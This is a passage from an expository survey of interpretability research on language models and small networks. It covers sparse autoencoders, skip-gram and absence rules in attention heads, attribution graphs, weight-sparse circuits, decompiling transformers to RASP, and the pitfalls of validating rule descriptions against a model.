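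| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact differences between numbers and between units | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| All the heuristic cues | 0.886 | 0.687 |

A surrogate that uses only which number and which unit is larger predicts the model better than the exact margin does. For nearly equal pairs, it even outperforms the surrogate with the full set of cues. It is close to a stereotype-like rule because it ignores how much larger the number or unit is. It also predicts the model well on questions the model often gets wrong, which the study of subtraction did not test.

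The comparison is somewhat unfair to the exact margin. A linear surrogate assumes that doubling the margin doubles the strength of the preference, but a model's preference may level off once one quantity is clearly larger. A curve based on the exact margin might therefore fit better over all pairs, though it would probably help less with nearly equal pairs, where the correct answer poorly predicts the model's answer.

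Sasaki and colleagues also intervened on the models' activations. They looked for one set of directions that carries the difference between the numbers and another that carries the difference between the units. They then replaced the values along these directions with those from other questions and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. The procedure worked better with these two differences than with the two quantities on a common scale or with the four original numbers and units.

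This result supports the separation into numbers and units, but it doesn't show that the model combines them crudely. The test used the sign of the sum of the two differences as the predicted answer, which is the correct rule, so a model that calculated both differences precisely and added them would pass. The evidence for heuristics comes instead from the errors and the surrogates. Sasaki and colleagues say that their methods do not uniquely identify the mechanism, and present the weighted cues as a simplified account of the models' behaviour.

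Their results also apply only to models that answer immediately. When they gave similar questions to Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which writes out its reasoning before answering, it often converted the units explicitly and sometimes checked the conversion in both directions. For easy comparisons, it sometimes wrote only that one quantity was much larger.

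## Rules read from the internal features of language models

Researchers who study arithmetic or Othello know the correct rule in advance and can sort a model's neurons by the numbers or squares they respond to. Ordinary text has no such categories, so to find rules for it, researchers first split a model's activations into features that people can recognise. They then use the model's weights to work out how those features affect one another.

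### From activations to features

A single neuron's activity is often a mixture, because networks store more features than they have neurons (superposition). A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that separates the mixture. It rewrites the activations x at one position in the text as

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j(x)\,d_j + \text{error}, \qquad f_j(x) = \sigma(\tilde d_j \cdot x)$$

Each d_j is the direction of one internal feature, and the n directions form a dictionary. The number f_j(x) is the strength of feature j, and σ is usually ReLU. Training adjusts both sets of directions to keep the error small, while a penalty keeps most of the strengths at zero for any given text. In the earlier pentagon network, the hidden values 0.31 and 0.95 would become "feature 2, at full strength".

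Dictionaries for language models are much larger. For GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million weights, Friedman and colleagues use a dictionary of 24,576 directions for activations of 768 numbers.

A dictionary shows which features are present in a text, but a rule needs a condition and a conclusion. People usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, and the label can be wrong. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a feature that they first took for a detector of sums ending in 5. It responds only when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which they could check by running the model on every two-digit sum. No such check exists for a feature that seems to respond to, say, polite refusals. Even a correct label doesn't explain what made the feature active or how it changes the output.

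### Rules for attention heads

Friedman and colleagues get both halves of a rule from the weights of an attention head. At position t, the head gathers information from the text so far:

$$y_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, W_V x_i, \qquad a_{t,i} \propto \exp\!\left(x_t^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_i\right)$$

Here x_i is the list of activations at position i, and W_V, W_Q and W_K are tables of learned weights. The attention a_{t,i} is the share of the head's output that comes from position i, and the shares add up to 1. Friedman and colleagues replace each x with its features from the dictionary. They also train a second dictionary on the head's output, and write u for the direction of one output feature. Two scores then describe how the input features affect it:

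$$\text{value}(k) = d_k^{\top} W_V^{\top} u, \qquad \text{attention}(q,k) = d_q^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, d_k$$

The value score measures how much an earlier feature k raises the output feature when k receives attention. The attention score measures how much attention k receives when feature q is present at the current position. If both are high, the rule is that k followed later by q activates the output feature. This is called a skip-gram rule because any number of other words can come between k and q.

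In the first layer, the input features correspond to individual words, which makes the rules easy to read. These are the scores for two output features:

| Output feature | Earlier word | Value score | Current word | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "If … then" | If | 0.139 | then | 0.132 |
| End of a web address | :// | 0.119 | com | 0.079 |
| End of a web address | twitter | −0.007 | com | 0.097 |

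One skip-gram rule explains most of the behaviour of the "If … then" feature. Some of the feature's other high-scoring pairs are harder to interpret, such as one that links "Both" to the word fragment "én" and apparently also to positions 69 and 81, although the test texts were only 64 tokens long.

The dictionary's features form about 604 million pairs, too many to rank for every output feature. Friedman and colleagues therefore kept the 100 earlier features with the highest value scores and, for each of these, the 100 current features with the highest attention scores. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs either by multiplying the two scores or by estimating each pair's effect on a sample of text. Their description predicts that an output feature is active whenever the text matches at least one of the chosen pairs.

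In a test of 100 output features from each attention head in GPT-2 small, about 100 skip-gram rules described a majority of the features well. Features in higher layers needed more rules, and the rules fitted them less well. This may be partly because the features in the input dictionary are not necessarily the ones the head's computation depends on.

The test was easy because it compared only the strongest activations (the top 100 texts according to the main text, 150 according to the appendix) with random texts where the feature was inactive. A random position in a random text is rarely the word "then", so a rule that checked only for "then" and ignored "If" would have done nearly as well as the full skip-gram. Distinguishing the two rules would require texts that contain "then" without "If", which random sampling rarely supplies. A rule set that never predicts activity also gets a precision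 of 100 per cent on this test. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of examples favours recall over precision.

A hundred rules per feature also adds up to a large total. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, each with an output dictionary of 2,048 entries. If every entry were in use and needed 100 rules, the full list would contain about 29 million rules, or roughly one for every four weights in the model, and it would not cover the neuron layers.

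### Words that switch a rule off

The web address feature in the table shows why a list of skip-grams can be incomplete. The feature is active at the end of "http://video.cnbc.com" but not at the end of "http://twitter.com". This is because "twitter" has a higher attention score than "://", so it draws attention away from "://" but contributes almost nothing to the output feature. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule, because the feature is active only if "twitter" is absent.

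The size of the effect depends on how strongly the features are active. Suppose each has a strength of 10 and no other words receive attention. Without "twitter", all the attention goes to "://", and the output is 10 × 0.119 = 1.19. With "twitter" present, the attention scores become 7.9 and 9.7, which gives "://" 14 per cent of the attention and "twitter" 86 per cent. The output falls to

$$0.14 \times 1.19 - 0.86 \times 0.07 \approx 0.11$$

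Most of the fall comes from the loss of attention, since the negative value score of "twitter" subtracts only 0.06.

People are unlikely to discover such a rule by reading the texts that activate the feature most, because those texts lack the suppressing word, or distractor. Friedman and colleagues found distractors in 5 to 25 per cent of the texts that matched a skip-gram. When they inserted one to four copies of a distractor into texts that activated first-layer features, average activation fell as they added more. This experiment is better evidence than the scores alone, because it shows the suppression in the model's own activations.

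The paper gives conflicting figures for how common absence rules are. Its abstract reports them in "over a fourth of features" in the first layer, while its introduction reports distractors in over a third of skip-gram features, apparently also in the first layer. The results section reports them in most skip-gram features. This last figure may cover all layers, since absence rules are more common in higher layers, but that wouldn't explain the difference between a quarter and a third. All these figures are rough because the researchers checked only the highest-scoring pair for each feature.

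A third type of rule depends on how often something appears. One feature in the first layer tends to be more active when the word "games" occurs several times. An attention head can count mentions if a marker at the start of the text takes up the rest of the attention. If the marker draws three times as much attention as one mention of "games", and other words draw none, then one mention gets 25 per cent of the attention, three get 50 per cent and nine get 75 per cent. A cut-off at 50 per cent would give the rule "at least three mentions". Friedman and colleagues found only a few counting rules.

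All three types of rule assume that a single feature at each position determines the outcome. In practice, several features are active at once, and their attention scores add up. For example, "then" might attend to "if" only when the two are close together, and describing that would require a longer rule.

### Tracing one answer through a model

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic describe the model's neuron layers, which Friedman and colleagues leave out. Their tool, a cross-layer transcoder, is closely related to a sparse autoencoder. It learns to predict the outputs of the neuron layers from their inputs, using features that are mostly inactive. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of every later neuron layer. The researchers substitute the transcoder for the neuron layers and call the result a replacement model.

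They built one for an 18-layer research model and one for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest version | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The researchers used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. This excluded easily predicted words, so the agreement rate on ordinary text would probably be higher. Because the original completed every test prompt correctly, the figure does not measure how often the replacement reproduces the original's mistakes.

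The replacement model gives a different answer from the original half the time, so it is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement by copying the attention patterns from the original model and adding an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the original's activations. These corrections guarantee exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the features are the right ones.

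The researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributes to the others and to the output. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where a_s is the strength of s and w is the weight of the connection for this prompt. Error terms appear in the graph as nodes that influence other nodes but have no inputs, so nobody can trace them further back.

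Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the least influential ones. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 for completeness, a measure of how much of the important nodes' input the graph explains. Cutting the graph to 55 nodes lowered the score to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 lowered it to 0.58. People then group nodes with related meanings by hand so that the diagram fits on a page.

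Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) apply the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph shows "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". The researchers tested the two-step account by suppressing the "Texas" features in the real model and activating "California" features in their place. The model then answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain.

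This case is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs give them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they have tried, which is their own judgement. They add that the published cases are a biased sample, and that even these reveal only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. On one prompt, a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had led the model to refuse.

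### Why one graph is not a general rule

The Dallas graph suggests a rule that could apply to any city: find the state, then name its capital. But the graph covers only one prompt, and extending it to others is difficult for several reasons.

One limitation is that the method copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". The useful rule is that the model finds the word that followed "Aunt" last time, but the graph leaves this out because that step takes place in the attention pattern. Similarly, when the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question and skips the step that picks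 out 1945.

The features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Features also became more specific as the transcoder got larger. Adding features to improve the fit can therefore make the rules narrower, so a description needs more rules.

A general account would use the transcoder's connections that are the same for every prompt. But with millions of features sharing the same activations, many pairs that are never active together have a strong connection by accident, and these connections have no effect on ordinary text. The researchers can filter them out by giving more weight to pairs that are often active at the same time. This makes the lists much more readable but also removes important connections. If one feature always prevents another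 from becoming active, the two never appear together, so the filter discards their connection. In the model, features for well-known people suppress a feature for "can't answer", which is the same kind of relationship as an absence rule.

The approach worked best when the researchers narrowed the domain. Using only features that are active on two-digit addition, they found that most of the general connections made sense and formed a larger version of the graph for 36 + 59. They could use all 10,000 possible sums, but for most subjects no one can list the relevant prompts.

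### Training networks to have short circuits

Another option is to train a network to be easier to describe. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) do this by keeping only the largest weights in each weight matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept across many neurons.

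The models were trained on Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a program. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right continuation a probability of about 86 per cent. They held everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss on code.

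The circuit for closing a quotation has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit therefore follows the rule "find the opening mark and repeat it". Its components have only 41 connections in total, including the 9 in the circuit, so little else in the network can interfere.

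A circuit for closing lists is more revealing because it explains mistakes. In Python, a list inside another list ends with two closing brackets. To detect a nested list, the circuit averages an open-bracket signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough, rather than counting the open brackets. The average therefore depends on the length of the text. In an illustrative case with 20 tokens, two open brackets give an average of 0.10 and one gives 0.05, so a cut-off of 0.07 would separate nested lists from flat ones. With 40 tokens, two brackets give only 0.05, and the model should treat the nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues found that the model does make this mistake on long lists. They could also make it treat a flat list as nested by putting an unmatched open bracket in a comment before the list.

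Although the task is to count brackets, the model is well described as averaging them. Long lists also made similarly capable ordinary models fail, which suggests that they may use a related method.

These cases are favourable, because Gao and colleagues picked three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day studying each by hand. The components of the bracket circuit also have many more connections to the rest of the network than those of the quotation circuit, including 283 from the bracket circuit's main channels alone. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain weights one at a time. It reports success for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, and far less success in ordinary models.

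The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as ordinary models of comparable capability. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope eventually to match GPT-3, a model from 2020, but think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models of the day.

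Rules found in a sparse model trained from scratch describe only that model. To explain an existing model, Gao and colleagues train a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the quotation-type signal in the sparse model and carried the change across a bridge, the existing model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect. Because the sparse model is a surrogate for the existing one, its rules need the same fidelity checks as any other surrogate's.

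### Turning a transformer into a program

Unlike a circuit, which usually covers inputs of one length and form, a program can cover inputs of any length. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate small trained transformers into a version of RASP. One operation selects earlier positions, another averages information over them, and others transform the result at each position or turn it into scores for the next token.

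Huang and colleagues prove that a network can be translated exactly into a program if a linear calculation can replace layer normalisation, a rescaling step in the network. The translation can be very long because it includes every path through the network. For a four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent character in a string, it has 16,201,616 lines. They then remove whatever has little effect on the output and, where they can, replace learned tables with standard ones such as "select the positions with the same token". This leaves a three-line program for this task, which averages the characters to get the share of each, uses the shares as scores, and turns the scores into a prediction. A one-layer network whose translation has 56 lines reduces to the same program.

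Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the program matches the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs. A match requires the same prediction at every position that counted in training, so the test is stricter for longer answers. If an answer had ten tokens and errors were independent, the program would need to agree with the network on about 99 per cent of tokens.

They trained the networks on short inputs and tested them on inputs up to three times as long. Successful extraction depended heavily on whether the network could handle the longer inputs.

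| | Algorithmic tasks | Formal languages |
|---|---|---|
| Networks that handled longer inputs | 8 | 14 |
| Programs extracted from these | 8 | 9 |
| Networks that did not | 3 | 3 |
| Programs extracted from these | 0 | 0 |

To sort numbers, the program repeatedly finds the smallest number larger than the one it just wrote. To copy a string that has no repeated tokens, it finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and writes the token that followed it. This is the same rule as in the "Aunt Sally" example, and here the description includes the attention step.

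Another program checks brackets nested up to four deep. Like the circuit of Gao and colleagues, it averages the brackets over the text, but it compares the result with the share of the text taken up by the start-of-text marker. There is exactly one such marker, so its share is inversely proportional to the text's length. The comparison therefore gives a true count at any length, and the program avoids the circuit's mistake on long lists even though both average the brackets.

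The number of lines understates the length of some programs. A line can contain a large learned table, and the sorting program includes a learned function that no standard operation could replace, although its inputs and outputs are readable. A failed extraction is also hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues argue that networks which can't handle longer inputs probably have no short program to find. This fits their results, but the method also failed on five networks that did handle longer inputs. One of these was trained on brackets nested three deep, and the method failed because it couldn't simplify the network's layer normalisation. That network may well have a short program too, since the method found programs for brackets nested two, four and twelve deep.

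Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could become a simple program, because its training text is so varied. They think it more plausible that language models contain small programs for individual tasks, such as the copying rule, but they have not yet tested this.

### Splitting up the weights

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, and researchers have to work out separately how one set of activations produces the next. Weight decomposition starts from the calculation itself by dividing each table of weights into simple pieces. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) gives the following form for the output of one table at position t:

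$$\hat y_t = \sum_{c=1}^{C} g_{t,c}(X)\,(v_c \cdot x_t)\,u_c$$

Piece c measures how much of the direction v_c is present in the activations x_t and adds a matching amount of the direction u_c to the output. The factor g is zero when the piece doesn't matter for the current token. Each piece therefore resembles a rule with condition v_c and conclusion u_c. But g can depend on the entire text X, so we can't tell from the two directions alone when the rule applies.

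*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports how many such pieces a small language model needs. The model has four layers and 67 million weights. The method allowed for 38,912 pieces across 24 tables, but only about 10,000 were used, and an average of 205 mattered for any one token. This is a large reduction from using every weight for every token, but it is still far from a rule with one or two cues, since specifying which 205 of the 10,000 pieces are in use can take about 1,400 bits per token.

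### Features that form curves

Dictionaries of directions represent each feature as a straight line along which a property gets stronger or weaker, but many properties don't have this shape. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* reports that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as loops, and years in history as a smooth curve. On a loop of months, the point halfway along a straight line from January to July is close to the centre, where there is no month.

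A sparse autoencoder can still reproduce such a curve by covering it with many separate directions, but it may be hard to tell from a list of those directions what the curve represents. Goodfire found a curve on which words are arranged by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The 23 dictionary features that make up this curve have labels such as words beginning with "Hor", human evolutionary history, and the boundaries between tags in web pages. None of the labels is about rhyme, so someone who read only the list would write 23 rules about unrelated subjects and miss the property that connects them.

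Goodfire shows the practical difference in a much simpler network that predicts the next image of a car moving in a valley. The network represents the car's position as a point on a curve in its activations. Moving the activations along this curve makes the predicted car travel smoothly up and down the hill, but moving them in a straight line between two points on the curve garbles the images or makes the car jump. A rule that treats position as a single direction would therefore predict the wrong result for many interventions.

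One direction is still enough to represent some features, such as whether a quotation began with a single or a double mark, which has only two possible values. Goodfire also acknowledges that sparse autoencoders are valuable for breaking down a model at scale, and its examples don't show what share of a language model's features are curved. But a short description of a curved feature has to give the shape of the curve and a formula for what happens along it. In modular addition, where researchers know both, a single cosine formula replaces a separate rule for every number.

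## Testing whether a rule description is true of the model

Most of the rules in the previous sections have a score for how well they match a model on some set of inputs. A good score can mislead because the rule may not match on other inputs, or a different rule may match equally well. Both problems affect rules read from inside a network as well as rules fitted from outside.

### Rules that fit only familiar inputs

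A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs researchers use to fit a description and the inputs they later apply it to. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) measured how such a shift affects simplified versions of a network. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and at most 10 brackets open at once. The networks had to predict the type of a closing bracket at least 10 positions after its opening bracket. The networks appear to do this in two steps. The first attention layer computes the depth at each position, which is the number of brackets still open. The second finds the most recent bracket at the current depth, which is the one to close.

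The researchers then shortened the lists of numbers that determine the second layer's attention, keeping only the directions along which these lists vary most in the training data. With four numbers per list, the simplified network made almost the same predictions as the original on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training. On strings with new patterns, the original was nearly always right, but the simplified version often differed from it. A version with eight numbers per list performed poorly at depths 11 and 12, which were deeper than any in training, although the original performed well there.

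The short lists seem to keep only coarse information, such as whether a depth is odd or even, which is often enough to identify the next bracket to close. After "( [", that is the square bracket at depth 2, which is also the last opening bracket at an even depth. But after the more deeply nested "( [ ( { } )", the square bracket is still next to close, while the last opening bracket at an even depth is the curly one at depth 4. A network that stored only whether each depth was odd or even would therefore predict a second closing curly bracket.

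A simplified network can also do better than the original. In another version, the second layer gave all its attention to the highest-scoring position. This version matched the original on every test set except the one with deeper strings, where the original was right about 75 per cent of the time and the simplified version was slightly more accurate. Anyone who studied only the simplified version would have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

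Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger networks that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the networks on Java functions and tested them on Java and three other programming languages. Among characters that the original network predicted correctly, they measured how often the prediction stayed the same after simplifying one attention head at a time. Agreement was consistently lower in the new languages, and the gap was widest for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. For one head, which seems to follow the same copying rule as the "Aunt Sally" example, agreement on repeated names was 75 per cent in Java and as low as 61 per cent in the new languages. Agreement was not clearly lower for more deeply nested Java, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

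The researchers used familiar inputs to choose which directions to keep, which may be part of the problem. If so, adding unfamiliar inputs would help. But a feature can matter a lot and vary little, and a method that keeps the directions with the most variation will drop it whatever inputs are used. The networks in this study were small, and simplifying a whole circuit instead of one head might produce larger gaps.

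### Many explanations that pass the same tests

XOR, the parity of two bits, outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The table compares two of the several ways to build it from simpler steps.

| a | b | Method 1: a or b | Method 1: a and b | Method 2: a but not b | Method 2: b but not a | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
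| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Method 1 outputs 1 if its first step gives 1 and its second gives 0. Method 2 outputs 1 if either of its steps gives 1. Someone who knows only a network's inputs and outputs can't tell which method it uses, but might expect to find out by examining its neurons.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search exhaustively. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled each neuron in a circuit with a logical step such as "a or b". Each label had to fit its neuron's activity and be consistent with the labels of the neurons feeding into it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid sets of labels each, for a total of 45,543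 explanations.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate results. They tested each group by replacing its activity with its activity on a different input. The group passed if the network's output changed exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways to place their intermediate results in the network.

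A single neuron can have several correct labels because the label depends on the cut-off chosen between "off" and "on". Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, a and b, which are each 0 or 1, so its activity is 0, 1 or 2. With a cut-off of 0.5 it computes "a or b", and with a cut-off of 1.5 it computes "a and b". The choice between these labels changes the labels available to later neurons.

Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. These figures are underestimates because the researchers skipped the larger circuits.

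The counts probably exaggerate the problem for richer tasks. XOR has only four inputs, so a label has to be right in only four cases, apart from a little noise. Networks that learned several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions, which is what we would expect if harder tasks constrain the labels more. But the problem persisted in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits, and combining any of them with the unchanged earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network.

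Choosing the shortest explanation doesn't settle which one is true either. Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask why one extra neuron should disqualify an entirely different account. They also consider accepting several explanations, as long as each one helps people predict or control the network. This seems right for someone who only wants predictions. It is less satisfactory for a claim about mechanism, because the two methods in the table give different accounts of what the network computes on the way to its answer.

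### How a flexible translation can match anything

In the swapping test, something has to translate between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. The simplest translation assigns each variable to certain neurons. Researchers more often assign variables to directions, as Sasaki and colleagues did for numbers and units, which makes the translation linear. In general, the translation is a reversible function φ. If h is the list of activations for one input and h* is the list for another, the network continues its calculation from

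$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\varphi(h),\,\varphi(h^*))\big)$$

where "swap" replaces the numbers assigned to one variable in φ(h) with the corresponding numbers in φ(h*). The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

The definition of the test doesn't require φ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task matches any network perfectly under five assumptions:

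- The inputs come from a finite or countable set, as texts and digital images do.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every possible output is reachable from every layer, given suitable activations there.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the middle assumptions. If every input produces distinct activations, a complex enough translation can identify the input and calculate the algorithm's variables itself. After a swap, it can produce activations that lead to the algorithm's output, whatever that is. The network then needs to provide little more than a record of its input. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

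The assumptions are fairly realistic for language models. The researchers show that transformers with random weights almost surely keep different inputs distinct, if we ignore rounding. Some networks could in theory be unable to produce certain outputs, but this seems rare in practice.

The theorem shows only that a suitable translation exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to find one by training. In one task, a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and picks one accordingly. The researchers tested it on Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million weights, of which only the larger ones learn the task. When the translation was itself a neural network, the algorithm matched models of every size perfectly even before they were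 trained, although a model with random weights doesn't contain this algorithm in any useful sense.

Restricting φ to linear functions makes it possible for the test to fail. In the largest Pythia model, linear translations came close to a perfect score only after training, and their score rose roughly as the model improved at the task. In a smaller network that compares pairs of number lists, linear translations found the intermediate results well in the early layers but much less well in the third. The difference between layers disappeared with the flexible translations.

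Allowing only linear translations can miss a true description, because a network might follow the algorithm but store its variables in a form that no linear translation can read. The restriction also isn't a complete safeguard, since linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a translation should be. Counting the translation in the description length would at least expose successes that depend on a complex translation, since a two-line algorithm that needs an eight-layer network to translate it would no longer count as a short description.

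Testing on new inputs also helps. The flexible translation failed on sentences with names that weren't used to fit φ. It had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a general correspondence between the model and the algorithm.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust linear translations. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that a swap along chosen directions can activate normally dormant pathways and so create an "interpretability illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues respond that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions observed in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method. Part of the dispute is about purpose, because a swap through a dormant pathway can still control the output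 but may be weak evidence of how the network normally produces it.

### A single direction for gender

Stereotypes in word vectors provide a case where a simple rule passed one test and failed another. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, proposed measuring the gender bias of a word w by its position along a single direction:

$$\text{bias}(w) = w \cdot (\textit{he} - \textit{she})$$

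where each word stands for its vector, scaled to length 1. The measure agrees well with social stereotypes. It also suggests a remedy, which is to set this number to zero for every word that isn't gendered by definition, as "mother" and "queen" are. The researchers did this and also made the neutral words equally distant from both members of pairs such as "he" and "she". Stereotyped analogies, such as one pairing "sewing" with "carpentry", became less common, although "hostess" and "bartender" remained a pair.

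In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) measured how much gender bias remained in the altered vectors. They took the 1,000 words that had been most biased, half towards male and half towards female, and had a program sort their altered vectors into two groups, given no information about gender. The groups matched the original bias for 92.5 per cent of the words, compared with 99.9 per cent before the alteration and about 50 per cent for random groups. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It correctly identified the direction of the original bias for 88.9 per cent of them, down from 98.3 per cent before the alteration. For vectors made by another method, which concentrates gender in a single number from the start of training, the classifier was correct for 96.5 per cent.

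This happens because removing one direction hardly changes the distances between words with a similar bias. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, the first for gender, and "nurse" were (−0.3, 0.9), "receptionist" (−0.3, 0.8) and "captain" (0.3, −0.7). Setting the first number to zero makes all three words neutral by the formula, but "nurse" is still next to "receptionist" and far from "captain". In the real vectors, "nurse" also remains close to "caregiver" and "teacher".

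The associations that remain may not all be bias. The most biased words included "teammates" and "knee surgery" on one side and "sew" and "watercolors" on the other. A program could sort these correctly just by separating sport from crafts, and removing that difference would remove part of what the words mean. Less extreme words would probably be harder to sort. Gonen and Goldberg are more concerned about uses such as screening job applications, where a program trained on biased decisions could use these associations without using the words "he" or "she".

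The formula is therefore a good measure of gender bias but a poor description of where the vectors store it. Many correlated features carry the same information, so one direction can predict the stereotype well even though other features also encode it.

These vectors give each word the same numbers in every sentence, whereas a current language model computes new activations for each context. The percentages therefore don't apply to such a model, though the same method can be used to test it. To test a claim that a model stores a stereotype in one direction, a researcher can remove that direction, train a new classifier on what remains, and check whether the model's answers still change when only the gender in a sentence changes. The last step matters because a classifier may recover information that the model never uses.

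### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

A description can also fail when researchers ask a model to use its knowledge for a new purpose. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived these orbits from a force between the sun and each planet,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Either account is good enough to predict a planet's path, but only Newton's gives the force.

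Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on planetary positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. It forecast orbits very well, with errors one step ahead about 6,000 times smaller than those of a predictor that always repeats the last position. Its predictions for new systems had an R squared above 0.9999, but a high R squared is fairly easy to reach here because planets move little between observations. Based on the study's error figures, repeating the last position would score about 0.998 if we measure variance around each orbit's average.

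The researchers then trained the network further to predict forces (fine-tuning). After seeing the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. On five samples of test data, the program found five different formulas, and none resembled Newton's law. One was

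$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

and three of the five didn't include the distance at all. As a control, the researchers used a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities. From its predictions, the same program recovered Newton's law for all five samples.

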